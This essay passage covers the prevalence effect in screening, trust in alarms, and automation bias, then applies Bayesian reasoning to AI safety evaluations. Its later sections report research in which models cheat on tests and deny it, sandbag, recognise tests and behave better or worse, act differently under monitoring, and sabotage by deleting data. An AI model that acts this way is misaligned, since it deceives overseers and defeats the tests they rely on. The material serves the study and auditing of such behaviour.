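People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had 12 people look for a tool among overlapping, see-through pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that there was nothing to find when tools were rare. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

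The volunteers in the earlier experiments had no training and nothing at stake. By contrast, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new American airport security officers on five blocks of simulated bags. Threats were common only in the fourth block, and the officers were better at finding them there than in the first three. They also did better in the fifth block, when threats were rare again, than they had at the start.

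The effect may be strongest for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players check luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff points out that although up to 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer.

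The best evidence from real work comes from radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Half showed cancer. The extra cases raised the share with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory, knowing it was a study.

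| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were all visible. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight. But the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, and only one radiologist read each case in the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists were probably more careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, which would have made the difference in missed cancers smaller.

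### A higher bar for saying yes

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates how well people can see a target from how willing they are to report one. The theory assumes that viewers report a target when an image looks more suspicious than some cut-off, called the criterion. Images with a target look more suspicious on average, but some harmless images look more suspicious than some real targets. Raising the criterion therefore produces more misses and fewer false alarms, whereas seeing less well produces more errors overall.

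Psychologists call the viewer's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart "sensitivity". Unlike the sensitivity of a test, it doesn't change when the criterion does.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their criterion for reporting one by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. Their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The analysis also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because they lacked the necessary data.

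People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) argue that rarity changes both how much evidence people need before reporting a target and how long they look before answering "absent".

Some misses may be slips of the hand. A person who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again and notice the target a moment too late. In one laboratory task, people who could take back their last answer no longer had a high miss rate for rare targets. But in later work with luggage images, people still missed some kinds of rare target. Such slips may also explain less in radiology, because a radiologist writing a report has time to change her mind.

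A change of criterion only partly fits the radiologists' results. If they had simply become more reluctant to report cancer, a standard signal detection calculation predicts that the share of healthy cases they flagged would have fallen from 27% to about 10% as the share of cancers they missed rose from 12% to 30%. It fell only to 20%. With just 50 healthy cases, the difference could be partly due to chance, but perhaps the radiologists also found it harder to tell cancer from healthy tissue on an ordinary working day.

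Raising the criterion can be reasonable when cancer is rare. A faint shadow is then less likely to be cancer, so a radiologist who calls women back above a fixed probability of cancer should want stronger evidence. Whether the shift went too far depends on how the harm of the extra missed cancers compares with the harm of the false alarms avoided. Among 10,000 women, 30 of them with cancer, moving from the laboratory error rates to the clinic's would mean about five more missed cancers and about 700 fewer false alarms. The change does more good than harm only if missing a cancer is less than about 130 times as harmful as calling back a healthy woman. The study's cases weren't typical of ordinary screening, so this figure is only a rough guide.

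### What feedback does

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In 2018 Levari and colleagues showed people a series of dots ranging in color from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people started calling purplish dots blue. The same thing happened when threatening faces and unethical research proposals became rarer.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the difference depended on whether people were told if they were right. They analysed data from 51 people who each judged whether dots were blue, 600 times with feedback after every answer and 600 times without. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% partway through both conditions. After the drop, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue when they got feedback and more of them blue when they didn't.

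Lyu and colleagues propose that people without feedback notice only that they keep saying "no" and start saying "yes" more to compensate, while people with feedback see that more of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave the same pattern, except that people who had started with feedback stayed cautious when it stopped.

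In the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, feedback after every answer increased the shift in criterion by about one standard deviation. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the prevalence effect in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right. But radiologists still missed more cancers in the clinic, even though they don't immediately learn whether they read each mammogram correctly. They may have learned the same caution from years of seeing mostly healthy patients.

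The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven things Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped people find rare targets was a short burst of common targets with feedback, like the fourth block the airport officers completed. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it only lowered the criterion. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could measure how many cancers their staff miss by routinely slipping known cases into the workload, as the researchers did.

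### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

Many screeners work with a device that checks first and sounds an alarm. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes two ways of trusting such a device. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not worrying when it is silent. Each should depend on a different predictive value:

| | Trusting the device means | Should depend on | Error that undermines it |
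|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | Acting (compliance) | Positive predictive value | False alarms |
| Alarm is silent | Carrying on (reliance) | Negative predictive value | Misses |

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on its silence. If it is, frequent false alarms should make people slower to act on an alarm without making them trust its silence less. In the experiment, 32 students kept a moving target on track while watching for system faults with the help of an imperfect alarm. An alarm that missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance. One that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more.

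This result seems strange because an alarm that goes off at the slightest sign of trouble should rarely miss anything, so its silence deserves more trust. But a person who hears repeated false alarms may reasonably conclude that the device works poorly overall. False alarms are also much easier to notice than misses, since they interrupt whatever the person is doing.

People also tend to respond to alarms in proportion to how often they are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about nine in ten students did this. If a quarter of alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of all alarms. This is usually the wrong policy. Someone who can't tell which alarms are true and answers a quarter of them at random will ignore three-quarters of the real emergencies, and three-quarters of their responses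 will still go to false alarms. By the threshold formula, such a person should answer every alarm if responding does at least three times as much good in a real emergency as it does harm in a false one, and otherwise should answer none.

### Do tornado warnings cry wolf?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado appears in the warned area. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms will lead people to stop taking shelter. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of warnings that were false alarms in the area where each tornado struck. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher.

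The analysis adjusted for other differences between places, but it had no data on whether anyone had ignored a warning, which surveys can collect. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, though their beliefs about the local false-alarm rate had little relation to the actual rate. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between the actual false-alarm rate in their county and whether they took shelter. People there thought warnings were more accurate than they are.

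So the evidence that false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings is mixed. The casualty data cover real disasters, but counties with many false alarms may differ from other counties in ways the analysis didn't control for. The surveys cover behaviour directly but rely on what people remember or say they would do. It also isn't clear how the false-alarm rate could affect people who misjudge it, unless they have learned it from experience without being able to state it, as screeners seem to learn how rare targets are.

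People get far more practice with laboratory alarms than with tornado warnings, since a student may hear dozens of alarms in an hour and a household may get a few warnings a year. Sheltering also takes only a few minutes and may save a life, so continuing to respond can be the right choice even when most warnings are false.

### When the computer is wrong or says nothing

An AI system can suggest a diagnosis instead of only raising an alarm, and automation bias can lead people to follow that suggestion when it is wrong. One proposed remedy is selective prediction, in which the system withholds answers that are likely to mislead. Developers have mostly tested it in simulations, which assume that people who get no answer will decide as they would have without the system.

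Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. They used 45 written cases based on real hospital patients with breathing failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause alone or together. Each clinician decided on treatment for three patients without AI and then six with it. About half, chosen at random, saw all of the AI's predictions. For the others, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and the screen showed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was marked for hiding.

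| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong advice clearly made decisions worse. Withholding it returned unneeded treatment to its level without AI, but clinicians still missed needed treatment more often than they had on their own. They missed it about as often when they saw the wrong prediction, so hiding the prediction was better than showing it. Still, withholding advice didn't have the neutral effect that the simulations assume.

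Clinicians may have taken "defers to you" as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box saying it didn't mean that. Or the diagnoses the AI showed may have come to mind more easily. In Meyer's terms, they relied on the absence of an AI diagnosis, which gave them no information. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before showed almost none of this effect, but they were also older and more often physicians, and the trial was too small to compare such groups properly.

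The trial has other limits. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change. The remaining drop in accuracy when the AI withheld its answer, from 62% to 55%, could be due to chance. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose which advice to hide. No real system can do this, so it would hide more good advice and show more bad advice.

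### Advice that makes a rare disease look common

An AI system can also give people a false idea of the base rate. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in Britain, mostly without medical expertise, to decide from a list of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They judged 60 patients with advice from a system trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 with advice from one trained mostly on dengue cases.

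The dengue-heavy system's advice doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced system. Over the 60 patients, people also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the dengue-heavy system's advice on each one, whereas with the balanced system they became less likely to. They seem to have picked up the dengue-heavy system's tendency to suggest dengue as well as following its individual suggestions, although the researchers decided to look for this trend only after registering their plan.

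von Felten and colleagues conclude that participants showed little base-rate neglect about dengue at the outset, because they chose it less often than a cold. That seems generous. By the study's own estimates, about a quarter of first answers were dengue, a disease that participants had just read was almost unknown in Europe.

People also rarely followed the dengue-heavy system when it correctly contradicted their first answer. They switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced system. The researchers interpret this as too little trust, but much of the correct advice was presumably "dengue", and someone who remembered how rare dengue is had good reason to reject it. Rejecting it counted as an error because dengue was far more common among the invented patients than it is among Europeans. Both systems were also designed to give wrong advice half the time, so a good deal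 of distrust was justified.

### Radiologists who read with AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

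Wrong advice from a usually reliable source will mislead anyone who gives it the weight it deserves, so radiologists' errors after wrong AI advice don't show that they trust AI too much. A radiologist could avoid such errors entirely only by ignoring the advice, and would then lose its benefit when it was right. To find out whether people give a computer too much weight, researchers have to compare those people's final estimates with what Bayes' theorem gives from their own reading and the AI's together.

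In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether professional radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI's predictions contained useful information but didn't improve diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own readings, which is the reverse of automation bias. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image.

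Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two readings were independent, the chance would rise to 64%. If both were based on the same shadow and the AI's added no information, it would rise only to 31%. The repeated bowel cancer test in the first section had the same problem.

Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that hospitals would do better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. Current systems are much stronger than the one they tested, so giving the AI too little weight is now a more serious mistake. *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) later analyzed 140 radiologists and found that AI improved the performance of some and worsened that of others. Neither years of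 experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted which radiologists it would help.

Real screening programmes can avoid part of the problem by changing how they assign mammograms to radiologists. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025), an AI sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with hardly any more false positives. Sorting also puts many of the cancers into a small group where radiologists expect to find some, which may have reduced the prevalence effect. The trial can't separate this from the benefit of having the AI mark suspicious areas.

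### Rare events on paper and at work

Doctors in the surveys mostly overestimated the chance of a rare disease, whereas screeners at work miss rare targets. Studies of gambling choices show a similar contrast. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered people either a certain win of 3 or a 10% chance of 32. Among those who read the odds, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who learned the odds by trying both options as often as they liked. Many in the second group had tried so few times that they had seldom or never seen the big win, so their experience itself was misleading.

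Radiologists have seen enough mammograms to know roughly how rare cancer is, so small samples can't explain why they miss cancers. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues note that people who know how rare targets are still miss them, and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) cites evidence that expectations from experience affect a search differently from those from instructions. The slideshow of 100 patients that improved physicians' estimates of predictive values might therefore also make them miss more cases if the disease were rare enough, though nobody has tested this.

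The two tasks also require different judgments. Doctors answering the questionnaire interpret a positive result they are given, while radiologists decide whether a result is positive. A radiologist could easily tell a researcher that a positive mammogram means an 80% chance of cancer, yet pass over a faint shadow because such shadows are almost always harmless. None of these studies gave the same people both tasks, so it isn't known how often the two errors occur together.

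## What an AI evaluation result can show

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers and government institutes run evaluations before a model's release, partly to decide which models need closer study or stronger safeguards, so many of these evaluations work as screening tests. A positive result means the testers found what they were looking for, such as skill at breaking into computers or a tendency to deceive users, so a model that "passes" a safety test has tested negative.

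### Capability and behaviour

A capability test checks whether a model can do something, such as find a security hole in a program. In a behaviour test, the model has an opportunity to do something undesirable, such as lie about its work, and evaluators see whether it does.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model did the task, so it has the ability | The model lacks the ability, or the testers didn't draw it out |
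| Behaviour test | The model misbehaved in the test, and may or may not do so in ordinary use | The model behaved well in the situations the testers tried |

A success on a capability test is usually the strongest of these results, because a model can rarely complete a hard task by luck. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because the testers may have given poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) points out that if sandbagging is possible, a test can establish a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper limit.

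Capability tests can also give false positives, because models sometimes cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, put five of them through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. All five cheated in some runs by breaking a rule or taking a shortcut that the task didn't allow. When testers asked them afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised that it was taking a web research test and obtained the answers. Its score then overstated its research skill, but it had shown a different ability that may worry a safety tester more.

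### A thousand clean tests

Negative results on behaviour tests are the hardest to interpret. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company that has built a coding assistant and worries that it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and will deliberately write insecure code. The company initially assumes a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, then runs 1,000 tests. Suppose that a misaligned model misbehaves on 1% of inputs, independently each time, that an aligned model never does, and that the testers notice every instance.

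A misaligned model then has a 99% chance of passing any one test, so a single clean test has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and provides almost no information. But a thousand clean tests multiply the odds by 0.99 a thousand times, or by about 0.00004 in total. The odds that the model is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

This calculation has the same weakness as the one for two bowel cancer tests in the first section, since it assumes that the tests make independent errors. Suppose instead that one misaligned model in ten recognises tests and always behaves well in them, while the other nine misbehave on 1% of inputs as before. After n clean tests, the rule becomes

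odds after the tests = odds before × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ)

| Clean tests | Chance of misalignment, independent errors | Chance if one misaligned model in ten recognises tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 30% |
| 300 | 4.7% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 9.1% |

Of 1,000 such models, 500 are aligned and 500 are misaligned, and 50 of the misaligned ones recognise tests. Enough testing exposes the other 450. That leaves 550 models with a clean record, 50 of which are misaligned, and further tests can't distinguish these 50 from the rest.

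The two columns hardly differ after 100 tests, so the mistaken assumption causes the largest error when the record looks most reassuring. A company that wanted to claim odds of 1 in 20,000 would need reason to believe that fewer than 1 in 20,000 misaligned models can recognise its tests, and more tests of the same kind can't provide it.

The figure of one in ten is only an illustration. Kovařík and colleagues consider the extreme case in which every misaligned model can tell tests from real use, and conclude that passing the tests then gives no information about how a model will behave after release. At the opposite extreme, where no model can tell the difference, a misaligned model that chose its rate of misbehaviour to get the most out of its release would misbehave on about 1 input in 1,000. It would have a 37% chance of passing all the tests, so a clean record would lower the chance of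 misalignment only from 50% to about 27%. The tests would still do some good, because over 10,000 uses such a model would write insecure code about 10 times, compared with 100 times for a model that misbehaved on 1% of inputs. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple mathematical models, since real testers also overlook some misbehaviour.

### Figures that AI evaluations lack

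Doctors can look up the base rate of breast cancer, but nobody knows what share of AI models are misaligned. The even odds in the example are an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If a test catches 90% of misaligned models and clears 90% of aligned ones, a clean result should lower a 1% estimate of the probability of misalignment to 0.1%, a 50% estimate to 10%, and a 90% estimate to 50%. Three people who started from these estimates would all have used Bayes' theorem correctly, and there is no known base rate to show whose starting estimate was closest.

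AI evaluations also rarely have a reference standard. No test can confirm misalignment as a biopsy can confirm cancer, and a record of what a model did may not show whether it is misaligned. *Misalignment classifiers* notes that a model might fail a test of dangerous capabilities deliberately or by mistake, and that a wrong answer can be a deception or an error. Without a way to find out which models are misaligned, testers can't calculate sensitivity or specificity as researchers can for mammograms.

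An estimate of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use is easier to check against a standard, because the developer can count cases after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made this check at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. Over three releases, the forecasts correlated closely with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect).

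The correlation overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are so much more common than others that even a rough method would rank them correctly. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation, though the simulation usually did better where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the worst case, the simulation predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies and the actual figure was 35.2. The reference standard was also imperfect. Williams and colleagues had validated their graders, but any misbehaviour that a grader can't recognise would be missing from both the forecast and the measured rate used to check it.

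Such a simulation is also unlikely to catch very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

AI evaluations also have fewer cases to draw on. A study of mammograms can include thousands of women, whereas there are few leading AI models, and they share much of their design and training. Success on five models from one family is much less informative than five independent successes, and the next family may differ in a way that makes the test fail.

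Related models can also share a cause of error, and so can different tests of the same model. In Canada, PCR tests exposed the bad batch of antigen kits, but if a model recognises tests in general, a different behaviour test may fail for the same reason as the first. This problem kept the chance of misalignment at 9% in the table.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted flaws

Researchers can work around the lack of a reference standard by creating cases themselves. They train a model to have a particular flaw, then ask auditors who don't know about it to examine the model. The share of audits that find the flaw estimates sensitivity. If the auditors also examine sound models, the share they clear estimates specificity. Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of this type in 2025, and others have since adapted the method.

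In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two they hadn't trained to do this. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each round, and a researcher who normally does this job had two hours to judge the five models.

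In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to underperform on some tests and gave three others harmless quirks that might look suspicious. A second team had to find the sandbagging models.

| | Flawed models found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

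In the first phase of the sandbagging audit, the auditors flagged four of the five models, but only one of those four was flawed. Flagging all five would have been slightly more accurate. In the second phase, wider access to the models helped the auditors find the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five correctly.

Neither study can give a reliable estimate of sensitivity. An audit that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three saboteurs one time in eight. One that wrongly flags half of all sound models would still clear both sound models one time in four. Taylor and colleagues state that they had too few models to estimate detection rates.

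The success of Treutlein's audit also depended on the human auditor. The automated auditor's report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of them. Someone who read only the summary would have missed the other two saboteurs, much as some clinicians in Zhelev's study misunderstood reviews they hadn't read in full.

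The two results differ so much partly because the flaws were different. Treutlein's saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, while the team that made the sandbagging models was trying to defeat the auditors. This resembles the spectrum effect in medicine, where a test looks more accurate in a study of very sick patients. *AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a larger collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. Audit success varied greatly with the training method used to plant the behaviour, even with the same auditing tools. An audit therefore has no single sensitivity, and nobody knows which planted flaws most resemble the ones that arise by accident.

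Even a rough estimate of how much misbehaviour a test detects would help people interpret its scores. *Calibrating alignment evals* gives the example of a model that passes 97% of its tests, which we can assume never raise a false alarm. If the tests detect 99% of misbehaviour, the 3% of failures include nearly all of it, and about 3 cases in every 10,000 tests go unnoticed. If they detect only 60%, the model really misbehaves 5% of the time, and about 200 cases in every 10,000 tests go unnoticed. Published scores rarely come with the detection rate needed to distinguish these two situations.

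### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine many behaviour tests at once. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of ordinary tests and real conversations and asked whether each was a test. It classified 99% to 100% of the records in every group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5% of the real conversations. The format often made the tests recognisable, for example because the questions looked like exam questions. The figure for simulated conversations was also 5%, which is the main attraction of using them.

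A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unless asked, or may behave the same way even if it does. In 27% of runs in tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested. To find out whether this awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to change the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion of being tested. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, according to the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Its ordinary test results had probably made it look somewhat better behaved than it was, although the suppression might also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

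In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without a line in the instructions announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up more widely, an obvious test could underestimate the newer model's cheating by a factor of five while getting the older model's about right, making the newer model seem to have improved more than it had.

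Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Many had misjudged the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61% of runs where they correctly guessed that they should heed the warning, but in 23% of runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions and so presumably took the warning for a trick.

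Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. This may also help explain peralice's result, because the added line described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark. The tests matched real situations only approximately, and all six models came from one company. Still, the study shows that awareness of being tested can cause false positives as well as false negatives, so a reader can't correct for it by always assuming that the true behaviour is worse.

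Developers have published more about how often models are aware of being tested than about the effects of that awareness. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader knows that the audit result is less reliable but not which way to adjust it. The true share could also be higher, since Anthropic says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

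The problem seems to be growing. In December 2026 OpenAI reported that its models get better at spotting tests with each generation, so a new model may recognise a test that its predecessor didn't. Mammograms don't lose accuracy because tumours become more sophisticated, but an AI evaluation's sensitivity, as measured with planted flaws, may be out of date when a new model arrives.

That same month, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), based on its tests of models before release. AISI found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than it had expected. Models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).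 Testers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. If models write out less of their reasoning, a transcript that never mentions a test will become weaker evidence that the model hadn't noticed it was being tested.

Outsiders have started to check some of these tests. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot at OpenAI to assess how well the company's behaviour tests capture deception and similar problems (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

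### Training on a test and selecting by it

Developers can use an AI test's results to change the model, whereas a mammogram doesn't change the tumour. How they use the results determines whether the test stays useful. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two ways of using them. It assumes that 90% of the models a company trains are misaligned, and that the company's test flags 90% of the misaligned models and passes 90% of the aligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones.

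If the company discards every model that fails and trains a new one with a different method, the model it keeps is one of these 180, so it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the company instead trains each model until it passes, the 810 misaligned models that would have failed probably change just enough to pass. Nearly all 1,000 then pass, so a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. The test works on strangers in the street, but not if they have already seen the sentence on a poster.

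So training on a test can destroy its value as evidence, while selecting by it needn't. But selection is only this harmless if each new model has its own independent chance of being aligned. One comment on the post objects that in reality the methods may mostly work or mostly fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the company's methods produce aligned models and a 90% chance that none do. The number of earlier failures then matters:

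| Models discarded before one passes | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% |

Each failure is evidence that none of the methods work, and a later pass doesn't cancel that evidence. If the company keeps trying, some model will eventually pass whether or not any of the methods work, so an outsider who hears only that the final model passed should put the chance of alignment at 10%, as if there had been no test.

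Real development falls between these cases. Companies use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which the post acknowledges is a step towards training on the test. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment, and that how well developers can measure alignment afterwards depends on what they leave out of training. A reader interpreting a clean result therefore needs to know whether the developer trained on anything resembling the test and how many earlier versions failed it.

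## How developers, buyers and governments have read AI evaluation results

Researchers know much less about how people read AI evaluations than about how doctors read mammograms. Two small studies interviewed people who use the results at work. Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment that gives officials or the public the same AI safety result in different forms, as Ben-Shlomo and colleagues did with doctors and a blood test. The rest of the evidence comes from real decisions by AI companies and governments. Those decisions had high stakes, but they can't show what the same people would have done with a clearer report.

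### Benchmarks at work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about whether benchmarks affected their choices. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy.

People working in research, products and policy all used scores to compare models. In research, a better score was often enough evidence by itself. One team leader said that journals and conferences won't publish a method that doesn't beat the benchmark. People who worked on products or policy wanted more evidence before they acted. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against it, because of a benchmark, and a venture capitalist said that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda".

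Low scores counted for more than high ones. A very poor result could end a project, while a good one rarely settled that a model was ready. This makes sense if nearly all suitable models do well on a benchmark but many unsuitable ones do too. Suppose there are 100 models on the market and 20 of them would do a particular job:

| | Would do the job | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 19 | 40 | 59 |
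| Low score | 1 | 40 | 41 |

A model with a low score has a 2% chance of being suitable, so the buyer can safely drop it. A model with a high score has only a 32% chance, so the buyer needs to try it out.

The same habit would mislead someone looking for a dangerous ability. A low score would reassure them, but, as the previous section explained, it is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A safety official who wrongly trusts a low score may clear a dangerous model, which is a more serious mistake than a buyer missing one good product.

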